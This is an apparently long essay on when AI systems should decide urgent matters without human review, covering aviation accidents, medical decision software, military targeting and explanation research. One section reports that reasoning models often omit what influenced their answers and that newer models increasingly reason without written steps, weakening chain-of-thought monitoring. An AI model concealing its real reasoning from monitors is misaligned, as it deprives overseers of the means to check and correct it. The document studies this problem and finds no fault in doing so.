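A training course that warned her about automation bias might lead her to override the program more often. She would follow wrong advice less often but also reject more good advice, and the hospital might count the course as a success while more patients got the wrong treatment. Praising the program's record would have the opposite effect, and she would follow more of its advice, both good and bad. To reduce both kinds of error at once, she needs a better way to tell good advice from bad, such as a new test or a fact the program lacks.

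Another proposed remedy is to hide the machine's least reliable advice. In the simulations in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), this helped when the human was better than the machine. When the machine was better, showing all its advice worked best, because hiding some left people to rely on their own weaker judgment.

Experience may not teach doctors when to override. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as sensitive or not sensitive to a drug. Both groups responded equally to the drug, but the physicians had trouble learning this from the outcomes.

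Pooling human and machine answers avoids the problem by giving nobody a veto. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Pooling requires several independent opinions, which a hospital might collect within an hour but a driver has no time to gather.

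### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, two planes were flying on crossing paths at the same height over southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board, most of them children, and the other was a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his radar. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

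Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, its TCAS instructed it to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft were descending when they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

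The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the system as a backup to air traffic control. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

The accident is good evidence that someone has to decide before an emergency whose instruction prevails, because nobody could have established who was right in the 36 seconds after TCAS told the Tupolev to climb. It also shows a danger peculiar to coordinated machines. The Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev climbed, so overriding the instruction to climb made that descent deadly.

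The Überlingen collision is weaker evidence for letting machines act alone. TCAS only advised the pilots, and under the new rule pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves. The Tupolev's crew were choosing between instructions from TCAS and a controller, not backing their own expertise against the machine's. A single disaster also cannot show how often overrides help, because cases where a crew rightly ignores a warning and lands safely rarely get attention.

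### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The software relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with switches on his control column. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

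The same aircraft had the same fault the evening before. That crew switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, reportedly because a third pilot riding in the cockpit suggested it, and landed safely.

Boeing then reminded pilots about the switch. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with a faulty sensor reading used it. They then had to raise the nose by turning a wheel by hand, but the wheel was too hard to turn at the speed they were flying. When the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

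Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that this assumption did not account for the many alarms a faulty sensor would set off at once. The pilots had the authority to stop MCAS throughout both flights, but the Lion Air captain did not know what was causing the problem, and the Ethiopian crew could not complete the remedy they had learned.

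MCAS followed a simple rule using one sensor, and nobody had shown that it made better decisions than pilots. These crashes therefore do not show that people should make the final decision when a machine is more expert than they are. Boeing's redesign kept the software but made it compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never push harder than the pilots can pull. Each of these changes would probably have prevented the crashes without requiring the pilots to react faster.

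### Approving targets in the Iran war

A person can approve every decision without really reviewing any. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve.

Similar worries surround the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000 (GZERO Media, 2026). Commanders still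 make the final decision, but Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding.

Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds. A hundred reviewers working eight hours each would have almost ten minutes per target, and ten would have about one minute. So the number of reviewers and the information they can look up matter as much as the formal requirement for approval.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from 157 to 175, and most of the dead were children. The cause remains disputed:

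- EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relates a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision.
- The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people and outdated information.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
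- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

If Semafor's sources are right, slower approval might not have saved the school. Reviewers who checked the target against the same outdated records would have had little reason to doubt it, however long they took. They needed independent information, such as recent satellite images, which showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and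 the military's systems were not connected. Like Meehl's broken leg, the changes could have justified an override, but word of them apparently never reached anyone who could have stopped the strike.

The argument that machines get better results does not clearly support delegating targeting decisions either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. Maven has changed since then, but by those figures it was not expert even at recognising objects, let alone at deciding what to attack.

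### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight required, because they follow the algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The policies can then legitimise flawed or controversial systems. For example, an agency that could not otherwise defend a risk score for defendants can point out that a judge has the final say, and can blame the judge when things go wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

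Defenders of oversight can reply that people catch gross errors and know things that machines do not, and the evidence supports both points. The intensive-care doctors stopped five out of six dangerous doses, the clinicians reading knee scans were right in two-thirds of the cases that the AI got wrong, and an analyst had apparently seen that the site in Minab had changed. Green's claim that people are unable to oversee machines is therefore too strong if it covers all oversight.

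This reply does not refute Green's claim about legitimacy. Doctors who can recognise an absurd dose may not be able to improve on a plausible one, and a rule that merely requires a human to be present does not distinguish between the two tasks. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Green's demand for evidence is also practical, since the knee study needed only 40 clinicians and two rounds of scans to measure how many mistakes the clinicians caught and how many they introduced.

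### When an override helps

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four requirements that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. The person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. The Lion Air captain lacked the knowledge, while the Ethiopian crew had it but lost the power to change the outcome. A reviewer who has already approved hundreds of targets that day may still have the power to override but lack the knowledge, self-control and motivation to use it well.

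Someone can meet all four requirements and still make results worse by overriding a better program whenever they disagree with it. Overrides are most likely to help when the machine has made a gross error, when people have a better record on that kind of case, or when the person knows a decisive fact that the machine doesn't have and has time to check it. Any other people or machines relying on the original decision also have to learn of the change in time.

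Delegation can erode the skills people need to override a machine. Mitchell and colleagues cite an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. A hospital that keeps doctors as a safeguard against gross errors therefore has to have them practise in a simulator or keep treating some patients themselves, even if the program would treat those patients better.

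## What explanations are for and what is lost when they come too late

To find out whether the program has missed a decisive fact, the doctor has to know which facts it used. She needs an explanation, an account of why the program reached this decision in this case. Suppose the explanation lists two main reasons for starting the vasopressor: the patient's blood pressure is falling, and the patient has already had three litres of fluid. The doctor ordered three litres, but the nurse has given only two.

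If the doctor reads the explanation before the drug starts, she can check the decision and catch the mistake. If the drug is already running, the patient's family can use the explanation to contest the decision and get the treatment changed. The explanation can also show the program's engineers that the program counts fluid as given as soon as a doctor orders it. The hospital can use the explanation to answer for the decision when someone asks what went wrong.

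Only the check must happen within the decision window, so contesting, learning and answering can still be possible when there is too little time to check. The driver behind the van cannot read anything in nine-tenths of a second, but an investigator can use the car's records the next day to find out why it braked. Delay makes contesting less useful, because a family can have a drug stopped but nobody can undo a collision. The later uses also depend on good records. If the hospital kept only the patient's chart, and a nurse had since corrected it to two litres, engineers could not reproduce the mistake.

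### Weaker grounds for overruling, and one safeguard fewer

A doctor who cannot examine the program's reasons has a weaker case for overruling it. In the earlier example, she and the program disagree about 34 patients in 100, and the program is right about 27 of them. Suppose she has time to examine its reasons and finds a fault in them for five of the seven patients it gets wrong, but also thinks she has found one for three of the 27 it gets right. If she overrides the program only for those eight patients, 92 in 100 get the right treatment. Without that time, she knows only that she disagrees, so the best she can do is follow the program, which gets 90 right.

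By the same figures, two more patients in 100 get the wrong treatment because nobody has time to catch mistakes that a doctor could have caught. If the program counts fluid that the patient never received, nobody at the bedside will notice. Confidence in the program then has to come entirely from tests before it goes into use and checks afterwards.

A hospital that tested the program while doctors read its explanations would have measured a 92% success rate, but would be wrong to expect that rate once the program acted alone.

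How much is lost depends on how well explanations expose mistakes. If the doctor found faults for only two of the seven patients and still raised three false objections, reading the reasons would lower the total to 89, so patients would be better off if she had no time to read them.

### How the FDA treats urgent software

American regulation of medical software already depends partly on whether a professional has time to check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals from regulation as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. A program has to meet four criteria:

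1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, instead of relying primarily on them.

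The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. One example is a program that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm. Such a program remains a regulated device, and its maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it, because the doctor will not have time to examine its advice.

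The imagined sepsis program would fail the first, third and fourth criteria, since it reads monitors continuously, prescribes one treatment and leaves the doctor an hour at most. But a program can fail the fourth criterion even when the doctor has plenty of time. Another of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after an annual mammogram, fails it because the program does not adequately disclose what information it used or which factors most influenced its suggestions.

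In its 2022 guidance, the FDA put the rule about urgent decisions under the third criterion, and critics objected that the law doesn't mention time there. In January 2026 the agency moved the rule to the fourth criterion. The law firm Covington notes that the overall approach is unchanged. But the rule is easier to defend under the fourth criterion, because independent review takes time. The agency also became more lenient toward programs that offer a single recommendation, and will not enforce the device rules against them if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other criteria.

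The FDA has not defined how urgent a decision has to be. Under its guidance, a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours remains regulated. But at a public meeting in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software warning of harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion, and that use in acute care does not by itself determine whether it fails. A company whose program gives doctors six hours' warning therefore cannot tell whether it needs clearance. Comparing the time available with the time a proper review takes, which companies could measure, would be more useful. The guidance mentions usability tests, but the official said the agency had no specific recommendations about them.

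### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

The FDA's approach assumes that a professional with enough time and information can review a recommendation. A 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues casts doubt on this. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw explanations with an AI's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions. The explanations were heat maps highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the AI.

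Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. According to pslhub's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a standard AI with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

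The biased AI's mistakes should have been fairly easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps showed that it was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians missed this while answering a survey, so the pressure of an emergency cannot explain their oversight.

An experiment much closer to the sepsis case also found that explanations made little difference. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Some cases came with a recommendation from the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues had trained on hospital records. Others also came with a list of the data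 that had most influenced the recommendation. The recommendation alone shifted the doctors' fluid doses by 90 millilitres an hour compared with no advice, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same either way.

Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case with or without an explanation. They rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings were no more likely to follow the explained advice. Nobody knows the right doses for these patients, so the study measured how much the explanations influenced doctors, not whether they improved treatment. Several doctors complained that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this is a problem for designing explanations, because a machine may be useful when it detects patterns that doctors do not recognise.

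Specialists reading scans also gained little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% of the time with the AI's prediction. When they also saw a heat map, they were right 88.5% of the time, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

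Explanations improved accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will look like an improvement.

Fluent explanations from language models may work in this way. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when it gave a persuasive or narrative explanation, but they were no more accurate, apparently because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), however, people were more accurate with advice from generative AI than with unexplained advice or with LIME, a standard method for listing the factors behind a prediction. The two findings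 are compatible, because relying more on an AI improves accuracy when its advice is mostly right.

Time pressure slightly lowered accuracy in the 2024 experiment and made people worse at judging when to follow the advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that pathologists estimating tumour cells moved an average of 49% of the way towards the AI's figure without a time limit and 55% with one. These effects are small, but they support the FDA's guidance, which asserts that urgency increases automation bias. Explanations can also take longer to absorb than an emergency allows. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some clinicians need substantial time to understand a model.

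A doctor who has no time for an explanation therefore probably loses fewer patients as a result than the two in 100 in the worked example. This strengthens the case for delegating urgent decisions, but it is a problem for hospitals that rely on doctors to review less urgent ones. A plain display of the data might work better than an explanation of the reasoning. If the screen shows that the patient has had three litres of fluid, the doctor can check that against the empty bags in a few seconds.

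### Accuracy without explanation

If explanations seldom help doctors treat patients, a good track record might be enough. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verified results can matter more than an explanation.

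A convincing explanation can mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats often precede a fatal rhythm. In a randomized trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (Echt et al., 1991).

Human expertise is partly unexplained too. Millar and Kerr draw on the sociologist Harry Collins, who found that scientists usually could not reproduce an experiment from the published instructions. They had to work alongside someone who had already done it.

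Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe evidence that could justify trust in a program nobody can explain, such as tests of the software, its performance under varied conditions, its history of success and failure, and experts' knowledge of the field. They also point out that a tool for explaining an algorithm is usually another algorithm, which someone then has to justify. But they don't think a reliable prediction settles what a doctor should do, because there are still ethical choices to make.

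In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam object in particular to explanations of individual decisions. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing which feature of that part affected the program's output. The doctor is likely to assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough testing instead, but accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

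A 1990s project on pneumonia shows why testing may not be enough. As Caruana and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. This was true in the data, because hospitals tended to put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care. A program that used the rule to send such patients home could have killed them. The most accurate model was a neural network, whose workings are hard to read. The researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern or others like it.

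More testing on old records would not have exposed the asthma rule if other hospitals treated asthma patients the same way. A randomized trial could have exposed it, but patients might have died as a result. London's argument depends on verified results, so it supports aspirin much better than it supports a sepsis program whose record comes only from patients treated by doctors. The researchers found the rule by reading the model long before any patient depended on it, and that kind of check is possible even when each decision must be made quickly.

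Rudin (2019) goes further in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, arguing that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She therefore wants models that people can read directly, and argues that they need not be less accurate. Her best-known example uses age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as a commercial system that can use more than a hundred factors.

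Rudin's proposal is more promising for a program that reads blood results than for one that has to recognise a van. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody has found a short list of rules that works as well as a large network for images or sound. Even a readable model would not help the driver in the moment, but it would give engineers and regulators more to inspect before the journey.

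### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Explanations can be false in ways that are hard to detect. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced what an image-recognition network had learned with random numbers. Several explanation methods still produced nearly the same heat map as before, so their maps mostly reflected the picture and revealed little about the network.

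Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which looks much more informative. To test whether it is, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

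Those models are now old, but newer ones depend even less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how difficult a maths problem could be before models needed to write down their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model that can reach the answer without written steps may not have used the ones it does write, so they are weaker evidence of how it got there, though they may still be accurate.

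The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better basic training can reason more without written steps, and concluded that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through what they write. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

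These findings matter for a medical program that uses a language model to explain its advice, but they do not apply directly to braking software, which may produce no written reasoning. They also matter for the checks meant to make up for the lack of human review. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one AI system reviews another's actions and written reasoning. If the reasoning is unreliable, that check becomes weaker. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor also undermines accountability.

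People's accounts of their own choices can be just as unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. A doctor who explains why she preferred fluid may be equally mistaken about what influenced her.

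A program has one advantage here, because investigators can rerun it with a single fact changed. If it recommends the vasopressor when the chart shows three litres and more fluid when the chart shows two, they know that the third litre made the difference, whatever explanation the program gave. They can't do this with the doctor, because she remembers her first decision. Reruns take time and complete records, so they are more useful for contesting a decision, learning from it and answering for it than for checking it before it takes effect.

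### The unexplained outcome

Millar and Kerr compare expert machines to the oracles of the ancient world. They expect people to rely on the machines rationally, because the machines succeed most often, while knowing that a particular decision may go unexplained. The paradox is that a track record can justify letting the program decide without explaining anything the program does.

Suppose the woman with sepsis dies, and her family asks why she was on a vasopressor. The hospital can reply that the program chooses the right treatment for 90 patients in 100. That is a good reason to let the program decide, but it does not explain why the program chose this drug for her, and it would be true whether the choice was right or wrong in her case.

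London could reply that doctors who prescribe aspirin are in the same position. Trials justify the prescription, even if nobody can say why this patient had a bad reaction. But the family may be able to learn more about the program's decision than about a reaction to aspirin. If the program recommends more fluid when it is rerun with the missing litre included in its data, the family has an explanation and the engineers have a fault to correct.

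The case is harder when all the data were correct and the program still chose wrongly. A rerun can show which facts led it to choose the vasopressor, but the only further explanation may be that most patients with those facts do better on the drug and this patient did not. A doctor defending her own choice might have no better explanation.

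## Values, consent and the claim to a human decision

The sepsis program could have every fact right and choose the treatment most likely to keep the woman alive, and she might still have refused it. High doses of a vasopressor can severely reduce blood flow to the fingers and toes, and some people who survive septic shock lose them to amputation. Whether a treatment that saves more lives is better for her than one that leaves fewer survivors disabled depends on what she values.

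Suppose that 100 patients like her would fare as follows under two treatments (the figures are invented):

| Treatment | Recover fully | Survive with a severe disability | Die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 60 | 22 | 18 |
| Milder | 70 | 6 | 24 |

The stronger treatment saves six more lives per 100 patients. Let *v* be how good the patient thinks life with the disability would be, on a scale where death is 0 and full recovery is 1. The stronger treatment is then worth 0.60 + 0.22*v* to her and the milder one 0.70 + 0.06*v*, so she should prefer the stronger one only if *v* is above 0.625.

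A program that maximises survival in effect sets *v* at 1 for everyone. It would give the stronger treatment to a woman whose *v* is 0.4, and this would count as correct in a track record based on survival. If many patients share her view, a 90% success rate overstates how often the program gives people what they want.

Few decisions are purely technical by this standard. Emergency braking requires judging how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one crash. But people probably disagree much less about that tradeoff than about living with a severe disability.

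### Values as settings

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her example was Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer program, which sorted treatments into recommended, possible and not recommended, and ranked them by how long patients survived free of the disease. McDougall warned that the ranking served one goal, a longer life, whatever the patient wanted. She also warned that doctors and patients might think the computer had worked out the right answer, because nothing on the screen identified the choice of goal as a value judgment.

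McDougall thinks a patient's values should shape Watson's ranking from the start, rather than come in only as a reaction to it. One reply is that Watson only gave advice, so a patient who preferred comfort to a few more months could still say so when her doctor showed her the ranking. The difference between advising and deciding came up in McDougall's exchange with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, which Debrabander and Mertes (2021) revisited in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. McDougall's case is even stronger under delegation, because if the program starts the drug itself, nobody sees the ranking first.

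McDougall proposes making such programs "value-flexible", so that they include each patient's priorities in the calculation. For the woman with sepsis, this could take one extra setting. Before her operation, a nurse asks how she would feel about surviving with a severe disability, and her answer determines *v*. Two days later, the program can use it in seconds.

A single number is a crude record of what a patient values, and it may be wrong. Healthy people tend to expect life with a disability to be worse than disabled people report it to be, so a patient might answer 0.4 and later be glad to be alive. Other patients won't answer, and the hospital will need a default for them. That default is a value judgment about strangers, so the hospital should choose it openly and with patients' help. The American Medical Association (AMA) likewise wants patients and patient groups to keep defining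 the outcomes and values that technology in medicine should serve.

### Owning a decision that nobody had time to weigh

Two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, argue in an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that treatment decisions must stay with clinicians (summarised in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they think that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because somebody has to decide which risks the patient should accept. Patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that no trial measured, so good medicine often departs from the technically correct answer. Parsons and Rodman want a clinician to be accountable for that departure, because she will weigh the options differently if she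 knows she will have to answer for the result.

Medical Economics reported an opposing argument in August 2026, based on Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to worsen the results of an AI that performs better than they do. Their experiments covered tasks with a measurable score, so the finding counts against doctors second-guessing the program's predictions but doesn't apply to asking patients what they want.

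Having to answer for the result can also distort a doctor's judgment. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she overrides the tool, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be held responsible if the tool turns out to be right. This gives her a reason to order a biopsy that she thinks the patient doesn't need.

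Parsons and Rodman also write that a clinician really owns a decision only if she "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome, a condition that is hard to meet when time is short. In the sepsis case, the doctor can meet it for the question of values. If the woman is conscious and thinking clearly, asking whether she would risk losing her fingers for a better chance of survival takes perhaps five minutes, much less than testing the program's predictions would take. But nobody reasons about an implanted defibrillator's shock before it happens, so by Parsons and Rodman's standard nobody owns that decision, and naming a doctor as its owner wouldn't change this.

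Their argument holds up better if the reasoning can happen before the device acts. A patient and her cardiologist can spend weeks discussing whether she should have a defibrillator, and can later agree to turn off the shocks if she is dying of something else. If they decide on one, they have weighed her circumstances and accepted the risk of needless shocks, and the cardiologist can answer for that standing decision, although neither of them can have weighed a situation they did not foresee.

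### What emergency medicine already allows

Doctors often have to treat people who cannot consent. If an unconscious patient will die or suffer serious harm without treatment, the law in many countries lets doctors go ahead on the assumption that most people would want to be saved. This is often called presumed consent, although the patient has not consented.

Evidence of what a patient wants can override the presumption that an unconscious patient consents to emergency treatment. In 1979 an Ontario doctor, David Shulman, gave blood to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car crash. A nurse had found a card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. Shulman may well have saved her life, but the courts ordered him to pay her $20,000. A program that maximised survival would also have chosen the transfusion.

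A program that acts alone therefore needs access to such refusals and must treat them as limits that a better chance of survival cannot outweigh. Advance directives, which record people's instructions for when they cannot speak for themselves, can supply some of these limits. But many patients have no directive, and a phrase such as "no heroic measures" is too vague to settle whether a program should start a vasopressor.

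Treatment protocols are a closer precedent for delegation. Paramedics can give adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction without a doctor approving each dose, because doctors have decided beforehand who should get it and how much. The patient may be too ill to consent. But unlike a program connected only to monitors and blood results, a paramedic can still notice a medical bracelet or hear a patient protest.

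Presumed consent to treatment also doesn't obviously cover letting a machine choose the treatment. A patient who wants the best chance of an outcome she values has good reason to accept whichever decision-maker offers it. But some people would object to a machine, and a hospital that plans to use one can ask patients beforehand whether they do. The woman with sepsis was in hospital for surgery, so staff could have asked her before the operation.

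### The claim to a human decision

Some people think that a patient is entitled to a human's judgment even if a machine would do better. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the European Commission's 1992 view that "human judgment must have its place" in decisions based on data processing. EU data protection law now gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that are fully automated. Britain has loosened its version of this right. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), many such decisions are now legal there by default if people can contest them and obtain human intervention. This default excludes decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as medical records.

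*The right to human decision* (2026) reports that China, the United States and the African Union have also endorsed some form of the right. The right might let people contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, let them opt out in advance, or keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. Contesting is compatible with delegation when the decision can be reversed, for example by stopping a drug. Opting out is also compatible if people can do it before the emergency. Banning machines from a decision rules out delegation, even for patients who would prefer the machine.

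Supporters of a right to a human decision often appeal to dignity. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) does so to argue that humans should make the final decision, or at least review it, in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that people who defend machines by listing the flaws of human judgment overlook them.

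In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined arguments like these and found that none justifies a general right. He takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq thinks the law should consider all the errors a system makes, and human review of every case may add more errors than it removes. For example, after the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from federal sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places they almost doubled.

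Huq also doubts that human decisions are always better for people's dignity. An official may rush through someone's case or take a dislike to them, and an impersonal program might be less humiliating. Some of the demand for human decisions may reflect what people are used to, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that this demand could in time give way to demands for decisions by AI. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a program that does not rely on flawed training data and that respects due process, privacy and equality.

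Huq's argument concerns governments that give people benefits or coerce them, so it does not automatically extend to hospitals. It is persuasive when the complaint is that machines make mistakes. But Huq also says that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, which, taken literally, would rule out delegating the woman's treatment. A more workable approach would be for people to settle the question of values and leave the predictions to the machine. The woman would then have a claim to have somebody ask what she wants, but not to have a human choose the dose.

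### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher raises an objection that would apply even to a well-calibrated machine. He thinks good results don't make a public decision legitimate unless the people it affects can take part in making it and understand how it is made. Relying on algorithms tends to reduce both participation and understanding. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The system is efficient, but the workers cannot find anything without the computer. He fears public institutions could end up in the same position.

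Danaher argues that citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, even if they know it usually gets good results. He doubts that human review would solve the problem, because reviewers may not understand the system either, or the only people who do may be a small group of experts, who would then hold the power. He also recognises that giving up such systems would mean losing real benefits, and he finds no satisfactory solution.

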